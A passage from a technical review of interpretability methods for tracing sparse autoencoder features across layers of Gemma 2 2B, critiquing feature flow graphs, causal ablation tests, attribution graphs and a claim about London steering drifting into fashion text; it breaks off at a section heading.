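The three SAEs must describe vectors in the same space. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs do not, because they take their input from a point in the attention block where vectors have 2,048 dimensions instead of 2,304. Laptev and colleagues therefore trained their own attention SAEs, whose features have no labels.

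The threshold for a high or low score varies from layer to layer, but one set of steering experiments used fixed cut-offs. The graph ended where the residual score fell below 0.5, and it left out MLP and attention features with scores below 0.15. These scores are cosines, so 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° and 0.15 to about 81°, which is close to perpendicular.

The graph follows only the best residual match at each layer. If the two best candidates had cosines of 0.41 and 0.40, the chain would continue through the first, although the second might have led to a different subject.

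### The particle-physics graph

The most fully described flow graph starts from feature 14548 at layer 24, which is labelled as particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles. Here are some of the labels on its path, from the earliest layer to the latest:

| Layer | Feature | Label, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14403 | Neglect or care in family relationships |
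| 2 | 12939 | Numerical data from surveys and observations |
| 4 | 11935 | Particle physics and interactions |
| 6 | 2452 | Dark matter detection and experiments |
| 7 | 16335 | Particle physics measurements |
| 11 | 7614 | Particle physics, especially W and Z bosons |
| 16 | 10649 | Particle physics experiments |
| 17 | 8130 | Gauge bosons and their interactions |
| 20 | 12523 | Particle physics and the Standard Model |
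| 24 | 14548 | Particle physics and Standard Model parameters |

The labels stay on particle physics from layer 7 onwards and move from measurements towards theory. The two turning points are layers 7 and 17. At layer 7, the feature scores only 0.30 with the dark matter feature before it, but 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and classification. At layer 17, it scores 0.48 with the previous residual stream and 0.79 with an MLP feature for gauge theories. Laptev and colleagues think the MLP added something to an existing theme at both layers, and call both features "processed".

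The label "processed" is hard to reconcile with the paper's four cases at layer 7, because a low residual score and a high MLP score mean "newborn". If the two predecessors are perpendicular, the squared cosine with each one gives the share of the new vector's squared length that lies along it. At layer 7 that share is 67% for the MLP feature and 9% for the dark matter feature. At layer 17 the shares are 62% and 23%, so "processed" fits better there.

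The labels at layer 7 are also a bit odd. The new feature's label is about particle physics, but the feature has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature whose label mentions datasets and machine learning and not physics. Either the MLP feature's label is incomplete, or two features can be this similar and still differ quite a lot in subject.

The cut-off of 0.5 from the steering experiments would end the graph at layer 17, because the next match is just below it at 0.48. This would exclude all the measurement and dark matter features. The match at layer 0 concerns family relationships, which can't sensibly be read as the origin of particle physics. How long the graph's history looks therefore depends heavily on where one decides to stop.

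### How often the predecessors are active

A high cosine similarity between two features would be weak evidence of a match if they were never active together. To check whether matched features are active together, Laptev and colleagues took 250 texts from each of four datasets: general web text, simple children's stories, mathematical writing and Python code. They picked five random tokens from each text and, for every active residual feature at every layer, recorded which of its three best matches were also active.

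Each feature falls into one of eight groups, depending on which of its three matches are active. A feature is "From RES" if only its residual match is active, "From MLP" if only its MLP match is, "From RES & MLP" if only those two are, and so on. If none is active, the feature is "From nowhere".

"From nowhere" was the largest group. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some features are active sporadically or that some matches are wrong. A feature can also fall into this group because its predecessor is present but slightly too weak for its SAE to register, and so counts as inactive. The same feature can be "From MLP" on one token and "From nowhere" on another.

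The cosine scores differ between the groups, as expected if cosines predict shared activity. Laptev and colleagues tested this for each pair of groups, at each layer and in each dataset. For example, "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT" differ only in whether the attention match is active, and their attention scores differed significantly in all of the tests. But their MLP scores also differed significantly in 72% of the tests and their residual scores in 67%, although the MLP match is active in both groups and the residual match in neither. The scores are therefore related to the activity of the predecessors, but they don't separate one source from another very cleanly. Even when the difference between two groups is significant, it can be small, and their scores can overlap a lot.

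The mix of groups changes over the 26 layers in roughly three phases:

- In layers 0–5, the origin of most features is uncertain, and "From nowhere" and "From RES" fluctuate.
- In layers 6–15, the proportions are fairly stable.
- In layers 16–25, "From RES" becomes more common. "From MLP" has a bump around layer 18 and then declines, which suggests that later layers create fewer new features.

Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, with phases at layers 0–8, 9–16 and 17–31. Its features were spread more evenly over the groups, and attention matches were active much more often. Laptev and colleagues suspect that their own attention SAEs for Gemma were not trained well enough.

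The instability in the first phase may come partly from the SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used average 141 active features per token at layer 2, 59 at layer 3, 125 at layer 4 and 68 at layer 5. After that, the number changes only slowly until the last layer. If Laptev and colleagues used the same SAEs, which is likely because Neuronpedia's labels were made for them, part of the change around layer 5 reflects differences between the SAEs. Balagansky and colleagues did get better predictions from their matches when they chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active features, but their label comparisons remained poor up to layer 10, so these differences can't be the whole explanation.

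The third phase seems to contradict the results for GPT-2 small, where the share of features that appear or disappear rises in the later layers. However, the two results come from different models and use different standards for matching features. A feature that narrows from evidence in general to evidence in court would probably not reach a correlation of 0.95, but it would count as "From RES" whenever the general feature is active on the same token. Both results would be true if later layers mostly refine existing features.

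### How high a cosine has to be

The algorithm always returns a best match, even for a feature with no real predecessor, so its scores need a baseline. A single pair of random directions would have a cosine close to zero, but the best match is the largest of many cosines. In $n$ dimensions, the largest of $N$ random cosines is at most around

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}} ,$$

which is 0.092 for $n = 2304$ and $N = 16{,}384$. This formula gives slightly too high a value, and the average best match is about 0.083. All scores in the particle-physics graph at layers 7 and 17 are far above this, and even the cut-off of 0.15 would almost never let a random match through.

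Real decoder vectors are not random. Suppose every decoder vector in two dictionaries has a cosine of 0.3 with one common direction and is otherwise random. Two unrelated features then have an average cosine of $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and the best of 16,384 matches reaches about 0.17, which passes the cut-off. The best random match also rises if the vectors lie mostly within a smaller subspace. With 200 effective dimensions instead of 2,304, it would be about 0.28, nearly as high as the link between the dark matter feature and its successor at layer 7. Both examples are hypothetical, but they show that the baseline of 0.08 is a minimum. A better baseline would come from the real dictionaries, for instance the best matches between layers that are far apart.

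Very strong matches tend to preserve meaning. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) expresses the similarity between matched features at layers 5 and 6 as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above a reference average. Pairs with a Z-score above 50 had a label similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 for pairs below 5. But the strong pairs were overwhelmingly features for single words, such as the names "Cruz" and "Matt", so it is less clear that a feature for a broad theme would persist as cleanly.

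Two features can be connected even if their decoder vectors have a low cosine similarity. For example, if a feature has a JumpReLU threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 0.9, an MLP feature that adds only 0.15 to the pre-activation raises the activation from 0 to 1.05.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for such cases between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, a very small model. They listed combinations of an earlier residual feature, an MLP feature and a later residual feature, then removed the MLP feature to see whether the later one changed. In 88% of the 38,125 combinations with a strong effect, the earlier residual feature and the MLP feature both had cosine similarities below 0.7 with the later feature. In 62%, both were below 0.4. In Gemma 3 4B the shares were 54% and 19%, but they tested only the 30,000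 highest-ranked combinations.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for flow graphs, which keep MLP features with scores as low as 0.15. They also count combinations rather than links, so an MLP feature that affects one later feature can be counted many times with different residual features. When the MLP feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the later feature, removing it had a strong effect in 70% of cases, compared with 14.5% overall. A high cosine is therefore good evidence of a link in this model, but a flow graph will leave out many features that matter.

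### How meaning can drift along a chain

The features at the two ends of a chain can be dissimilar even if each neighbouring pair is similar. For example, if three vectors in two dimensions point at 0°, 60° and 120°, each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.5, which is just enough to pass the residual cut-off, but the first and last have a cosine of −0.5.

The angles can add up across steps. If each step has a cosine of $c$, the angle between the ends after $k$ steps can be as large as $k\arccos c$, up to a maximum of 180°. This worst case occurs when every step turns the same way. If each step instead adds a component perpendicular to everything earlier in the chain, the cosines multiply and the ends have a cosine of $c^k$.

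| Cosine at each step | 2 steps, worst case | 2 steps, unrelated turns | 12 steps, unrelated turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

A chain from layer 12 back to layer 0 has twelve steps. Even if every step has a seemingly strong cosine of 0.8, the features at the two ends could point in exactly opposite directions. If the changes in direction at each step are unrelated, the cosine between the ends would be 0.07, which is below the average best match between random vectors. Every step would need a cosine of at least 0.991 to guarantee that the cosine between the ends is at least zero.

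Real chains could do better than this if the layers mostly leave a direction unchanged. Balagansky and colleagues measured how long meaning persists across layers in Gemma 2 2B by comparing the labels of features in layers 10, 12 and 20 with those of their matches in later layers. The similarity declined gradually and lasted for about five layers. They also compared direct matches between distant layers with matches composed step by step. The composed matches were adequate over short distances, especially in later layers, but diverged from the direct ones over longer distances. All of these chains run forwards from layer 10 or later, where the matches are best. A chain that runs backwards from layer 12 soon reaches the layers where almost no matched pairs had the same meaning.

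The two ends of the chain can be compared directly with one dot product. A high cosine would support the claim that the chain follows one concept. A low cosine could mean either that the chain switched to an unrelated concept or that the model kept the concept but gradually changed its direction, as the crosscoder features suggest it can. To tell these apart, one has to check whether the two features are active on the same texts and whether removing the earlier one affects the later one.

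## Whether the links between layers are causal

Similar decoder vectors don't show that an earlier feature produces a later one. The direct test is to remove the earlier feature and see whether the later one changes.

### Removing a predecessor

Laptev and colleagues tested whether the links are causal in Gemma 2 2B. They took 35 web texts, picked five random tokens from each, and looked at layers 6, 12 and 18. At each layer and token they sampled up to 25 active residual-stream features, for a total of 13,106. They set the activation of each feature's predecessor to zero at that token and checked whether the feature was still active at the end of the layer. They left out "From nowhere" features, which have no active predecessor to remove.

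They compared four ways of choosing the predecessor:

- the feature with the highest cosine similarity, as in a flow graph
- all five of the most similar features
- one of those five, picked at random
- the feature's partner in a one-to-one pairing of the two dictionaries

One measure of success was the share of targets that became inactive. The other was the relative drop in activation, $1 - z_{\text{new}}/z_{\text{old}}$, which is 1 if the target switches off and 0 if its activation doesn't change.

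Removing the most similar feature switched off the target much more often than removing a random one of the top five. The cosine ranking therefore helps somewhat to identify which features cause the target to activate, even among features that all resemble it. When the predecessor was in the MLP or attention output, removing all five had about the same effect as removing only the most similar one. The results differed mainly when a residual predecessor was active together with one from another module.

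Many targets had several active predecessors, and removing one of them had a weaker effect than removing a predecessor that was active alone. Switching off the target usually required removing all of them. Even with no active match left, the target was often about as likely to stay active as to switch off. Laptev and colleagues take this as a sign that their matching misses some of the causes.

The successes are also of limited value as evidence. In the residual stream, subtracting a vector before a layer also subtracts it after the layer, unless the blocks react to the change. If the predecessor is active at 10 and its decoder vector has a dot product of 0.9 with the target's encoder, the target's pre-activation falls by 9 through the residual connection alone. This is a causal effect, but it mostly shows that both features pick up the same component of the state. Testing the weak links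 would be more interesting, because the subject is most likely to change there. One example is the link between the dark matter feature and its successor in the particle-physics graph, which has a cosine of 0.30. An average over thousands of sampled features reveals little about such links.

None of the four methods removes an unrelated feature that is active on the same token. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many targets would switch off after any disturbance of similar size.

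### What the test leaves out

Laptev and colleagues changed the state at only one token. If the word "city" gets its London content from an earlier mention of London, removing the predecessor at "city" leaves the earlier token unchanged, and attention can copy the content to "city" again. The target then stays active even though a London feature at another token caused it.

Removing features one at a time can also be misleading when several act together. Suppose two predecessors each add 3 to a target's pre-activation, for a total of 6. Removing either one leaves 3, which keeps the target active if its threshold is 2 but switches it off if its threshold is 5. The first case counts as a failure and the second as a success, even though each predecessor supplies half of the total in both.

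Self-repair, the tendency of later layers to compensate for damage to earlier ones, is a further complication. Laptev and colleagues cite 2023 work on self-repair and suspect that it affects their steering experiments. The deactivation test takes its measurement at the end of the same layer, before later layers can compensate. Layer 15 could therefore restore the content of a target that switches off at layer 12, with little change in what the model writes.

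Finally, each test covers one layer, but a chain from layer 12 back to layer 0 has twelve links. If each feature supplied half of the next one's activation and had no other route to the later layers, the first feature would supply $0.5^{12}$, or about one part in 4,000, of the last one's activation. The chain as a whole would hardly matter, even though every link was causal. The experiment never removed a feature at the start of a chain and measured the one at the end.

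### Resemblance and influence

One can also calculate a feature's influence without removing anything. The pre-activation of a later feature $j$ is $e_j\cdot h + b_j$, where $e_j$ is its encoder vector, the row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that belongs to it. An earlier feature $i$ with activation $z_i$ puts $z_i d_i$ into the state $h$. Its direct contribution to the later feature is therefore

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j) .$$

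A flow graph instead uses the cosine between the two decoder vectors, $d_i\cdot d_j$. This measures whether the two features write in similar directions, whereas the product with the encoder measures whether one feature's output activates the other.

The two measures can disagree completely. Take a target feature in two dimensions with decoder vector $(0.8,\,0.6)$, encoder vector $(0,\,1)$, no bias and a threshold of 1. Two earlier features are active:

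| Earlier feature | Decoder vector | Cosine with target's decoder | Product with target's encoder | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |

The state is $(8.8,\,1.6)$, and the target is active at 1.6. Cosine matching picks A as the predecessor. Removing A changes the state to $(-1.2,\,1.6)$ and leaves the target unchanged, but removing B switches the target off.

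Such an extreme case should be rare among SAE features for the residual stream. An SAE has to detect the same directions that it writes, so a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are usually fairly similar. But a feature that describes a computation in an MLP may respond to one thing and write another. For example, it could respond to a basketball player's name and write the name of the sport.

### Getting past the MLP

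The product $z_i(d_i\cdot e_j)$ covers only an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one through the residual stream. The earlier feature can also act through an MLP block, where its effect depends on the rest of the state.

Researchers call a subnetwork that is responsible for a particular behaviour a circuit. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) extended automated circuit discovery from neurons to SAE features. A standard way to estimate the link between two such features across an MLP is to multiply the earlier activation $z$ by the rate at which the later activation $z'$ changes with it:

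$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} .$$

For example, suppose the MLP turns an earlier activation $z$ into $z' = \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$. At $z = 0.5$ the slope is zero, so the estimated influence is zero. At $z = 3$ the slope is 1, so the estimate is $1 \times 3 = 3$, but removing the earlier feature would lower $z'$ by only 2, from 2 to 0. The estimate is therefore an approximation, and it applies only to the text used to compute it.

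In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain why this dependence on the text matters. A test on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the MLP, but it wouldn't show whether English surnames would also activate that later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

Their solution is a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the MLP block. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Each MLP output then becomes a sum of decoder vectors, and the formula $z_i(d_i\cdot e_j)$ gives the direct influence of a transcoder feature on one in a later layer. Only $z_i$ depends on the text, so $d_i\cdot e_j$ describes the model's general behaviour, provided the transcoder imitates the MLP well.

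Researchers can use the fixed weights to find what a feature responds to, without any example texts. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames.

Attention adds a term for each earlier token $s$. If a head at token $t$ gives token $s$ the attention score $A_{ts}$, that token contributes

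$$A_{ts}\,\big(W_{OV}^{T}e_j\big)\cdot x_s$$

to the later feature, where $x_s$ is the state at $s$ and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies. Starting from one feature, a researcher can find its largest contributors, then their largest contributors, and so on back to the input. Unlike a flow graph, the result can cross from one token to another and can have many branches.

### An attribution graph, step by step

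Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed this into attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, to trace how a model produced one token on one prompt. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these for a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To build a graph, they run the model on the prompt and replace its MLPs with the transcoder. They add back the reconstruction errors to keep the output the same, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for this prompt. This makes all direct effects between features linear. The link from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has strength $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all direct routes between them. The graph also includes the prompt's tokens, the possible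 output tokens and the reconstruction errors. Since it can have millions of links, they prune it, typically to a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the explanation runs as follows:

1. The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for those words. "Digital" activates three, for different cases and contexts, which the researchers treat as one group because all three act on the same later features.
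2. Attention carries this information to the last position, where it activates features for saying a D, an A or a G in the right place in the acronym.
3. These activate features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the score of the token "DAG". The word features also raise it directly.
4. Features for being inside an acronym, and for an acronym that begins with N, raise the score further.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns, which the method does not cover.

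The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. For each group of features in turn, they set every activation to the negative of its normal value, a stronger change than removing it. As the graph predicts, suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". The test was fairly generous, however, because the researchers froze the attention patterns and, for each group, reported the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect on the output.

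### Known errors of attribution graphs

Transcoders only approximate the model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model without correcting its errors, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens would not inflate the figure. Adding the errors back makes the outputs match exactly, but the transcoder may still reach them differently from the model.

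To check whether the links are causal, researchers changed features and compared the effects in the graph's linear model with those in the original model. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. The researchers also compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Attribution graphs therefore predict causal links reasonably well, but they are less reliable across many layers, and tracing a concept through the whole model depends on those longer links.

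A more basic gap is that the graph records what attention copies from one token to another, but not why the model attends to the source token. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph for the answer "B" showed little more than a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", and left out how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

The graphs show only active features by default, so they also miss cases where a feature's inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer, so explaining an answer about Michael Jordan requires knowing why the inability features are inactive. When the transcoder reconstructs the state badly, as on a request written in deliberately scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the prompt are unexplained errors, and the graph can't trace the computation any further.

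Links computed from weights alone have another problem, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. In a crowded residual stream, two features can have a large product $d_i\cdot e_j$ by accident even if they are never active together. The 18-layer model's feature for saying the name of a game had many strong links of this kind to unrelated concepts. The researchers reduced the problem by weighting each link by how active the source is when the target is active:

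$$V'_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij} ,$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the link computed from the weights. A link of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0, while a link of 0.1 becomes 2 if the source is always active at 20 when the target is active. Many more of the strongest links then made sense, although the second case shows that the correction can also promote links that are tiny in the weights. Flow graphs use only weights too, so they could benefit from a similar check.

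The choice of transcoder affects how a concept appears to develop across layers. On a prompt asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, a graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, had a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original model contains that loop, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

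### Whether groups of features carry a concept

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler method than full circuit tracing. They looked for groups of SAE features that span several layers of Gemma 2 2B and together represent a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital of".

The researchers ran the model on a short prompt, such as one asking for China's capital after three worked examples. At each layer they kept the five most active features on every token, and linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped features active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, because these are usually too general to interpret. The remaining connected groups were the candidate modules, and two or three of them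 typically had a much larger effect on the output than the rest.

The effect of removing a module matched its role. The model normally gave "Beijing" a 97% probability as the capital of China. Without the China module, its top answers were the capitals of other countries, led by Madrid at 39%. Without the capital module, "Beijing" fell to 6.4% and "China" became one of the most likely answers.

The researchers also swapped modules by removing the one for the concept or relation in the question and amplifying another. They then counted how often the model's answer fitted the new concept or relation. For example, when they replaced the China module with the Nigeria module, the model answered "English" to a question about China's main language. They worded the test questions differently from the ones that had produced the modules.

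| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Using only the most influential feature in place of each module gave 83%, 83% and 75% on country facts. These features therefore account for most of the effect, but the other features in each module contribute too. The country modules were also quite specific, since removing them left accuracy at 100% on the verb task and 93% on translation. The verb modules were less specific, and removing them cut accuracy on country facts to 73%.

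These results are good evidence that a group of features across layers can carry a concept, but weaker evidence about the links between those features, because Deng and colleagues removed or amplified all features of a module at once. They didn't test whether the China feature at one layer activates the one at the next. The correlations can't show this either. If two features are active on only the same single token of the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, whatever they represent and whether or not one causes the other.

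The labels were often a poor guide to what a module did. No module from the prompts about Spain had a feature whose label mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" contained features labelled as about Scotland. Deng and colleagues therefore chose modules partly by hand, based on the effects of removing them. Some modules may also represent something other than the intended concept. When the researchers tried to steer the model towards the past tense of "sink", it wrote "sought" in one case and "slid" in another, so the module may have stood for words beginning with s. The feature labels come from Neuronpedia, like those in the flow graphs, so a chain of odd labels in a flow graph need not mean that the model has an odd association.

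### Tracing the effects of steering

Circuit methods can also trace the effects of steering a model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studies a vector that changes whether a model refuses a request, comparing steered and unsteered states on the same text in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. About a tenth of the connections between attention blocks, MLP blocks and the output were enough to reproduce 85% of the vector's effect on the next token.

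Vectors made by three different methods had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, but their effects travelled through almost the same connections, with an overlap of about 90% or more. Two fairly different directions can therefore have much the same effect in the model. However, these connections are between whole blocks, so the overlap doesn't show that the vectors affect the same features.

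Freezing the attention scores at their unsteered values made steering towards or away from refusal only 8.83% less effective, so this steering works mainly by changing what information attention copies rather than which tokens it copies from. If this also holds for features such as London, the omission of attention patterns from attribution graphs would matter less for steered text than for multiple-choice questions.

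*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a steering effect from feature to feature in Gemma 3 27B. The experimenters added a vector for a concept such as bread at layer 37 of 62 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. By default, "gate" features in later layers promote the answer "No". Soon after layer 37, steering activates other features that suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different suppressing features, but these act on a common set of gates.

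The link between the early features and the gates is negative, so when an early feature becomes active, the gate becomes less active. A flow graph can't represent this kind of link because it connects features only when their cosine similarity is positive. It would also have trouble where many unrelated concepts converge on the same gates.

Attribution graphs may also help in choosing which features to steer. *DifFRACT* (2026) tests this in a model that generates images. Its graphs separate concept features, which are active on the words for a concept, from context features, which are active on related words and influence the concept. In the experiment, researchers suppressed five features of each kind in 48 images. Suppressing the context features kept the object's shape but removed its identity in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% for the concept features. Suppressing the concept features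 replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images, compared with 6.3% for the context features. All ten features came from the graph of a single concept, and language models may behave differently.

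## The London feature and the turn to fashion

Laptev and colleagues use the London feature to argue that flow graphs can explain steering results. They conclude that the feature contains the meaning of its fashion-related predecessors, which would explain why Gemma 2 2B wrote about fashion when Chalnev and colleagues steered it strongly towards London. However, the fashion text and the flow graph come from different vectors.

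### What the steered model wrote

Chalnev and colleagues steered the base version of the model, which continues a text instead of answering questions. At each coefficient, they sampled 256 continuations of "I think", each 32 tokens long. They built the steering vector with their own method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), which derives it from measured effects on the output instead of using a decoder vector.

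There are a few samples at each of two coefficients. At 100, the best value for London, the model wrote about photographs "taken at the National Portrait Gallery in London", a mother's house in north London and a new series of *Sherlock*. At 160, one sample describes a designer's "kitchen installation recently designed in London inspired by the city", another describes a show at a London gallery "celebrating the French capital's fashion and design scene", and a third calls London's fashion scene "thriving with vibrant exhibits and exhibitions". The text at 160 was already starting to break down, with missing spaces and stray capital letters.

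The paper's main text describes the output above 160 as "focused entirely" on fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. The note beside the samples says "mostly", and one sample ends with London's restaurants. Both descriptions are impressions from reading the output, not counts.

The theme also appeared below 160. One of the four samples at 100 contains the phrase "the fashion scene in New York City continues to soar" and doesn't mention London, and the portrait gallery is similar to the later art exhibitions. Four samples are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that stronger steering amplified an existing theme.

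### The London and wedding curves

GPT-4o mini gave each text two ratings from 1 to 10, one for whether it discussed the target and one for coherence. Chalnev and colleagues averaged each set of ratings, rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1, and multiplied them. Without steering, the texts scored 0 for discussing the target (the behavioural score) and 0.64 for coherence.

As the coefficient grew, the behavioural score for London kept rising, to more than 0.9, while the score for weddings peaked at about 0.77 and then fell. Coherence rose slightly, to about 0.71, and then dropped. At the best coefficient, the product of the behavioural and coherence scores was 0.5380 for London and 0.5432 for weddings.

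The curves may differ in shape partly because a judge can recognise London from a single word in a broken sentence, whereas discussion of a wedding takes more text. The London curve also doesn't show the turn to fashion. A text about a London fashion show is still about London, so the behavioural score can stay high even when the texts cover far fewer subjects.

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, repeated the London task with 100 continuations and got a similar best score of 0.5570. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from coefficients above 150, where all the methods they tried produced "absurdly incoherent output". The fashion text was generated with a coefficient just above 150.

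### How SAE-TS builds its vector

SAE-TS starts from the effect vector $y$, the measured change in each SAE feature's average activation. Chalnev and colleagues measured $y$ for 50,000 steering vectors, all of them decoder vectors from a larger SAE of about 65,000 features at the same layer. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the effects of any steering vector $x$ of length 1:

$$\hat y = xM + b .$$

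The effect matrix $M$ has 2,304 rows, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and 16,384 columns, one for each feature. The bias $b$ is the part of the predicted effect that doesn't depend on $x$. For a single feature $j$, the prediction is

$$\hat y_j = x\cdot M_j + b_j ,$$

where $M_j$ is column $j$. Among all vectors of length 1, the one that points along $M_j$ gives the largest predicted rise in feature $j$. SAE-TS uses this direction and subtracts a correction:

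$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert} ,$$

and then rescales $s$ to length 1.

Because $x\cdot(Mb) = (xM)\cdot b$, a vector $x$ with a large component along $Mb$ has predicted effects $xM$ that resemble $b$, the effects common to steering in general. The correction subtracts $Mb$ to move the predicted effects away from $b$. The features with the largest biases include several that are active on the beginning-of-sequence token and one for repeated patterns.

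The formula does not explicitly account for side effects on other features. Chalnev and colleagues argue that the training data does this indirectly. Their loss rule gives a small coefficient to a direction that disturbs many features, so that direction has a small effect on feature $j$ and counts for less in $M_j$. The more obvious approach, which uses the pseudoinverse of $M$ to solve for a vector that raises only feature $j$, scored just 0.0722 on London.

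### The fashion features in the flow graph

The flow graph starts from feature 14455 at layer 12 and extends to both earlier and later layers. Laptev and colleagues report that the first half of the model clearly has fashion-related features. In the second half, they point to conference features at layers 17 and 18, which they connect with the shows and exhibitions in the steered text. They suggest reading the whole graph as "references to fashion and design exhibitions performed in London".

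The features before layer 12 can't have produced the fashion text directly. The steering vector enters after layer 12, when the earlier layers have already processed that token, so steering affects those layers only through words the model has already written. If the London feature contains fashion, its decoder vector must have a component that layers 13 to 25 process as fashion. Researchers could look for this component without a flow graph by comparing the decoder vector with those of fashion features in the same SAE.

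The conference features come after the steered layer, so the London feature can't have inherited them. They fit better with the idea that later layers add their own associations. A conference is only loosely similar to a fashion show, and someone who saw the conference label first would probably have predicted academic or business text.

The early fashion features are also weaker evidence about the London feature the further back they are, because meaning can change along a chain of matches. A fashion feature at layer 11 would be much better evidence than one at layer 3.

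### Two vectors for one feature

Laptev and colleagues attribute the fashion text to steering feature 14455 with a large coefficient. In the original experiment, the text came from the SAE-TS vector $s$, but the flow graph follows the decoder vector $d$.

Chalnev and colleagues also steered with the decoder vector, and its best score on London was 0.0061, compared with 0.5380 for SAE-TS. If coherence stayed near its unsteered value of 0.64, the behavioural score was about 0.01. They report no mentions of London with the decoder vector, even at high coefficients. At a coefficient of 120, one continuation reads "I have seen them on before. It is a very good idea." The other samples are similar fragments of chat and stray numbers, and none mentions fashion.

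Soo and colleagues found the same gap, with 0.0035 for the decoder vector and 0.5570 for SAE-TS. They state that both vectors targeted the same single feature, so the gap isn't due to different targets.

Which feature the original experiment targeted is slightly less certain. Chalnev and colleagues give the numbers of several other features in Gemma 2 2B, but not that of the London feature. The number 14455 comes from Laptev and colleagues, who used four other features from the same work in their own steering experiments. Their number for the wedding feature, 4230, matches the one Chalnev and colleagues give, so 14455 is probably right too. Their paper reports no new steering result for the London feature.

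Neither paper reports the cosine between $s$ and $d$, and the scores don't determine it, since a cosine of zero would fit them as well as 0.9. Even if the cosine were 0.9, the SAE-TS vector at a coefficient of 160 would push the state by about 70 in a direction perpendicular to the decoder vector, which could be enough to bring in London, fashion or both.

The formula for $s$ does allow a partial estimate. Let $m$ and $u$ be $M_j$ and $Mb$ scaled to length 1. Then

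$$\cos(s,m) = \sqrt{\frac{1-m\cdot u}{2}} ,$$

which is 0.71 if $m$ and $u$ are perpendicular. In that case, a coefficient of 160 pushes the state by 113 along the London column and by another 113 along the correction, which is the same for every target. Even if the London column pointed exactly along the decoder vector, the correction alone would turn $s$ 45° away from it. The real angle may be larger or smaller, but anyone could compute it with one dot product, since the effect matrix for this layer is public.

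Running the SAE's encoder on the SAE-TS vector to see whether fashion features become active can mislead. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* gives two reasons. Steering vectors lie outside the range of inputs the SAE was trained on, and they can point in the negative direction of a feature, which an SAE can't express because its activations are never negative. Subtracting $Mb$ could easily create such negative components. Dot products between $s$ and the decoder vectors avoid both problems.

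### Five explanations

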